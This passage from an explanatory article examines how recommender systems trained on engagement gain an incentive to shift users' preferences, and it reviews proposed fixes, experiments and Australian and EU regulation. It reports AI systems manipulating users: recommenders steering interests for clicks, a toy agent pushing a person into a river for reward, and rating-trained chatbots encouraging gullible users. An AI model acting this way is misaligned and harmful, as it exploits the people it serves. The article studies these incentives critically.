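The path-specific recommender shows A, and the company gives up 2.5 of the 6.5 clicks it could have had.

The default can be a policy, such as random recommendations. If engineers can't simulate that policy, they can use a rule for how interests usually develop, or assume that interests don't change.

The recommender still responds to changes that have already happened. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would still be in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some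 other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

### Shifting users by accident

When Farquhar and colleagues made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the open path. A recommender that explores can do something similar. If it shows a user B twice to learn more about B, then B becomes the better choice even with her interests held fixed at their new level, so the recommender keeps showing it. Her growing interest never counts as a gain, but she ends up with the same interests that ordinary training would have given her.

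The method is therefore safe only if the user's preferences are *stable*, meaning that actions which don't aim to change them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions, but they know of no way to prove it. The article that most interests a user today could also radicalise her, and the recommender would then show it because it appeals to her now.

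They tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because they saw nothing wrong with keeping users by serving them well. Three versions of the method slowed the change in preferences by similar amounts. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations.

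Using the method on a platform would require a simulation of its users. For effects over more than one step, no experiment can measure the path-specific score, because nobody can watch ten videos about B and keep the interests of someone who watched none. Errors in the simulation would make the recommendations worse, but they needn't bring back the incentive to steer users, provided the predicted interests don't depend on what the recommender shows. Somebody also has to decide which of a user's preferences are delicate, because the mathematics doesn't determine this. A company might reasonably protect her politics and leave her taste in music open to influence.

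### Rewarding what users say they value

Platforms can also ask people whether a post was worth their time, then train a model to predict everyone else's answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used such surveys. YouTube includes predicted survey answers in its ranking. One of its surveys offered choices from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", probably because people rarely give less than 4 on an ordinary five-point scale.

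Survey answers are scarce and hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) calls direct satisfaction signals extremely sparse and describes models that fill in missing answers from users' behaviour. The more a platform relies on clicks and watch time to fill in these answers, the closer its survey reward comes to an engagement reward.

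Rewards based on user surveys can still change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by users' predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this correlation.

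Surveys are most useful for identifying videos that people watch but regret, which get long watch times but low ratings. Surveys don't remove the incentive to change users, however. If each showing of B makes the user more likely to say that B was worth her time, the calculation is the same as for clicks, and a far-sighted recommender will show her B. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, chatbots trained on users' ratings learned to encourage gullible users to give in to temptation.

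Asking users about their lives as a whole would come closer to measuring what matters, but ranking changes rarely affect the answers enough to measure, so a recommender could learn very little from using them as a reward. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its change to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the new ranking and those who didn't.

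### Scoring the quality of items

A quality score rates an item without regard to who is looking at it, so a recommender can't raise the score by changing the viewer. But the company decides what counts as quality, and most platforms add the score to predicted engagement, which the recommender can still raise by changing the viewer.

Both YouTube and Facebook have tested quality scores on real users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Facebook removed several quality scores from some users' rankings, and those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Cunningham and colleagues' account of these tests suggests that quality scores can increase engagement in the long run, but that a company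 judging them by a two-week test would probably reject them.

### Rewarding agreement across groups

*Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that people on different sides of a divide both like. Suppose 60% of left-wing readers and 10% of right-wing readers would like post P, while 30% of each group would like post Q. If the groups are the same size, P gets more likes overall. A bridging rule that scores each post by its approval in the group that likes it less would rank Q first, because Q scores 30% and P scores 10%. The drawback is that left-wing readers are half as likely to enjoy Q as P.

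Twitter used this idea to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading tweets. Its researchers found that notes with support from both sides were more helpful and better at correcting false information. But notes are a small part of what people read, so this is weak evidence about how the idea would work for ranking a whole feed.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on real users for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension, which changed the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for everyone outside the control group. The rankings worked as follows:

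- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that contradict common ideas about each party.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
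- **Add News** inserted stories from credible outlets with a range of political views.

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party. Effects this small were within the margin of error of the Facebook election experiments, so the results don't conflict.

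Only two rankings had a significant effect individually. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD, and "Add News" reduced it by 0.044 SD. "Diverse Approval", the ranking closest to the rule in the invented example, did not have a significant effect.

Engagement changed little. Participants spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence.

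The researchers had planned to test ten outcomes, and the polarisation result was significant at the 5% level. If the rankings had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one outcome would reach that level. Somebody should repeat the experiment before a platform relies on the polarisation result. The changes in experience and in time on X passed a stricter test.

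*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted these rankings, because the change would reach phones, less polarised people would share less polarising posts, and creators would adapt to the new ranking. This is plausible, since ordinary tests miss a lot on a social network, but an experiment on individual users can't measure the larger effects.

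The researchers counted a change in people's attitudes as success, so bridging also steers users. They acknowledge this raises ethical and political questions, and say they want to make conflict more constructive rather than end it. Many people would welcome less hostility between parties, but someone who thinks the other party is dangerous might see the same change as manipulation.

### Whose preferences should judge the change?

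In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person has a separate reward function for each possible state of mind, so an engineer has to choose which one to use to evaluate each action. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make this choice.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at the time of the action | Favours making her easier to please |
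| Final reward | Hers at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Can hold her to preferences she would outgrow |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives no credit for improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at the time, if her preferences develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
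| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next step only | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Recommenders trained on engagement over time come closest to using real-time reward, which scores each moment by the preferences the user has at that moment. Final reward instead scores everything by the preferences the user ends up with. A system trained on final reward can increase the reward in a single step by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the outcome is then judged only by the Bob who likes conspiracy theories.

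Initial reward, which seems to protect users from this, can still keep them in a bad state or push them into one. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him, and will pull him back if he starts to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues also borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences keeps urging him to write, even after he has changed and values each further step at −10 points.

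Path-specific objectives have the same weakness. They are based on the preferences a person would have had under the default, and without the system's encouragement the man would have kept wanting to be a poet. He comes to hate poetry even though the system has no incentive to make him hate it.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would find it at least as good as no action:

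value of the policy, judged by θ ≥ value of inaction, judged by θ, for every θ

Here θ is a state of mind. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy is better for one version of the user without being worse for another. Bob's original self objects to any conspiracy video, so the system leaves him alone. It would also have to leave alone a user who could come to love classical music, if the first piece would bore her today and nothing else in the plan would make up for that, judged by her present tastes.

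Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept systems that do very little or judge for themselves which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic about the second option, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. Their framework also has no direct way to express a preference about one's own preferences, such as a wish to care less about celebrity gossip. A user may know she has such a wish even if it doesn't show up in her clicks, which is a good reason to let her choose what the feed does.

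### Do people use the controls they have?

On most of the platforms represented at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, only a few per cent of users adjust their feeds other than by following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1 and 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed.

The default has a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Because the default changed the share by a factor of nearly 50, neither figure is a good measure of what people want. Making controls easier to use also helps, and one platform increased use of its controls by up to ten times with prompts, better placement and similar changes.

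A chronological default would take the choice of posts away from the recommender, but it greatly reduces engagement. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that platforms have repeatedly argued that users say they prefer such feeds but engage less when they get them. Users may still be right about what they want, since they might have regretted some of the time they no longer spend on the platform.

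Chronological feeds also have drawbacks for users. In the Facebook election experiment, for example, they showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. Gauthier and colleagues' results on X suggest that turning the algorithm off may not undo its effects.

### Australia's new law

Australia's parliament passed a digital duty of care law on 25 November 2026. Social media platforms must offer an easy-to-find switch that turns off algorithmic feeds, according to Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*. They must also assess the risks of addictive design, such as endless scrolling and popularity counts. The law takes effect in a year. Companies that breach the duty face fines of A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, and users will be able to sue them. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable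 harms*, adds that platforms must assess their risks in writing every year.

How many people use the switch will depend on how platforms present it. When the government announced the bill in September, it said that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed (AP's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026)). A direct question should reach far more people than a setting they have to look for. Most experts would have preferred to make algorithmic feeds opt-in (Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026)), and Meta's figures on like counts suggest that an opt-in default would make a large difference.

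The switch lets users turn the platform's recommender on or off. Neither setting provides personal recommendations without an engagement reward, for users who want them.

### The European cases against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. It also requires them to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, and the European Commission is now applying this requirement to TikTok's design.

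In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features breached the Act because they could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

In a second preliminary finding, on 6 November, the Commission objected that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok's "For You" feed shows, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It found that TikTok had identified some of these risks but had not analysed them properly or set up adequate safeguards. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).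 TikTok can still contest the evidence. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

The Commission's case doesn't depend on whether the recommender had an incentive to change users. A myopic predictor could produce the same stream of sad videos by following each one with another, and so could a path-specific recommender if the user was already sad. A duty to reduce harmful effects therefore covers accidental shifts in users that changes to training would not prevent.

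*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) argues that meaningful reform requires binding design rules rather than quick fixes. A rule limiting repeated videos about self-harm would be fairly easy to write and check. A rule against changing users' preferences would be much harder, because a regulator would first have to decide how those preferences would have developed without the feed.
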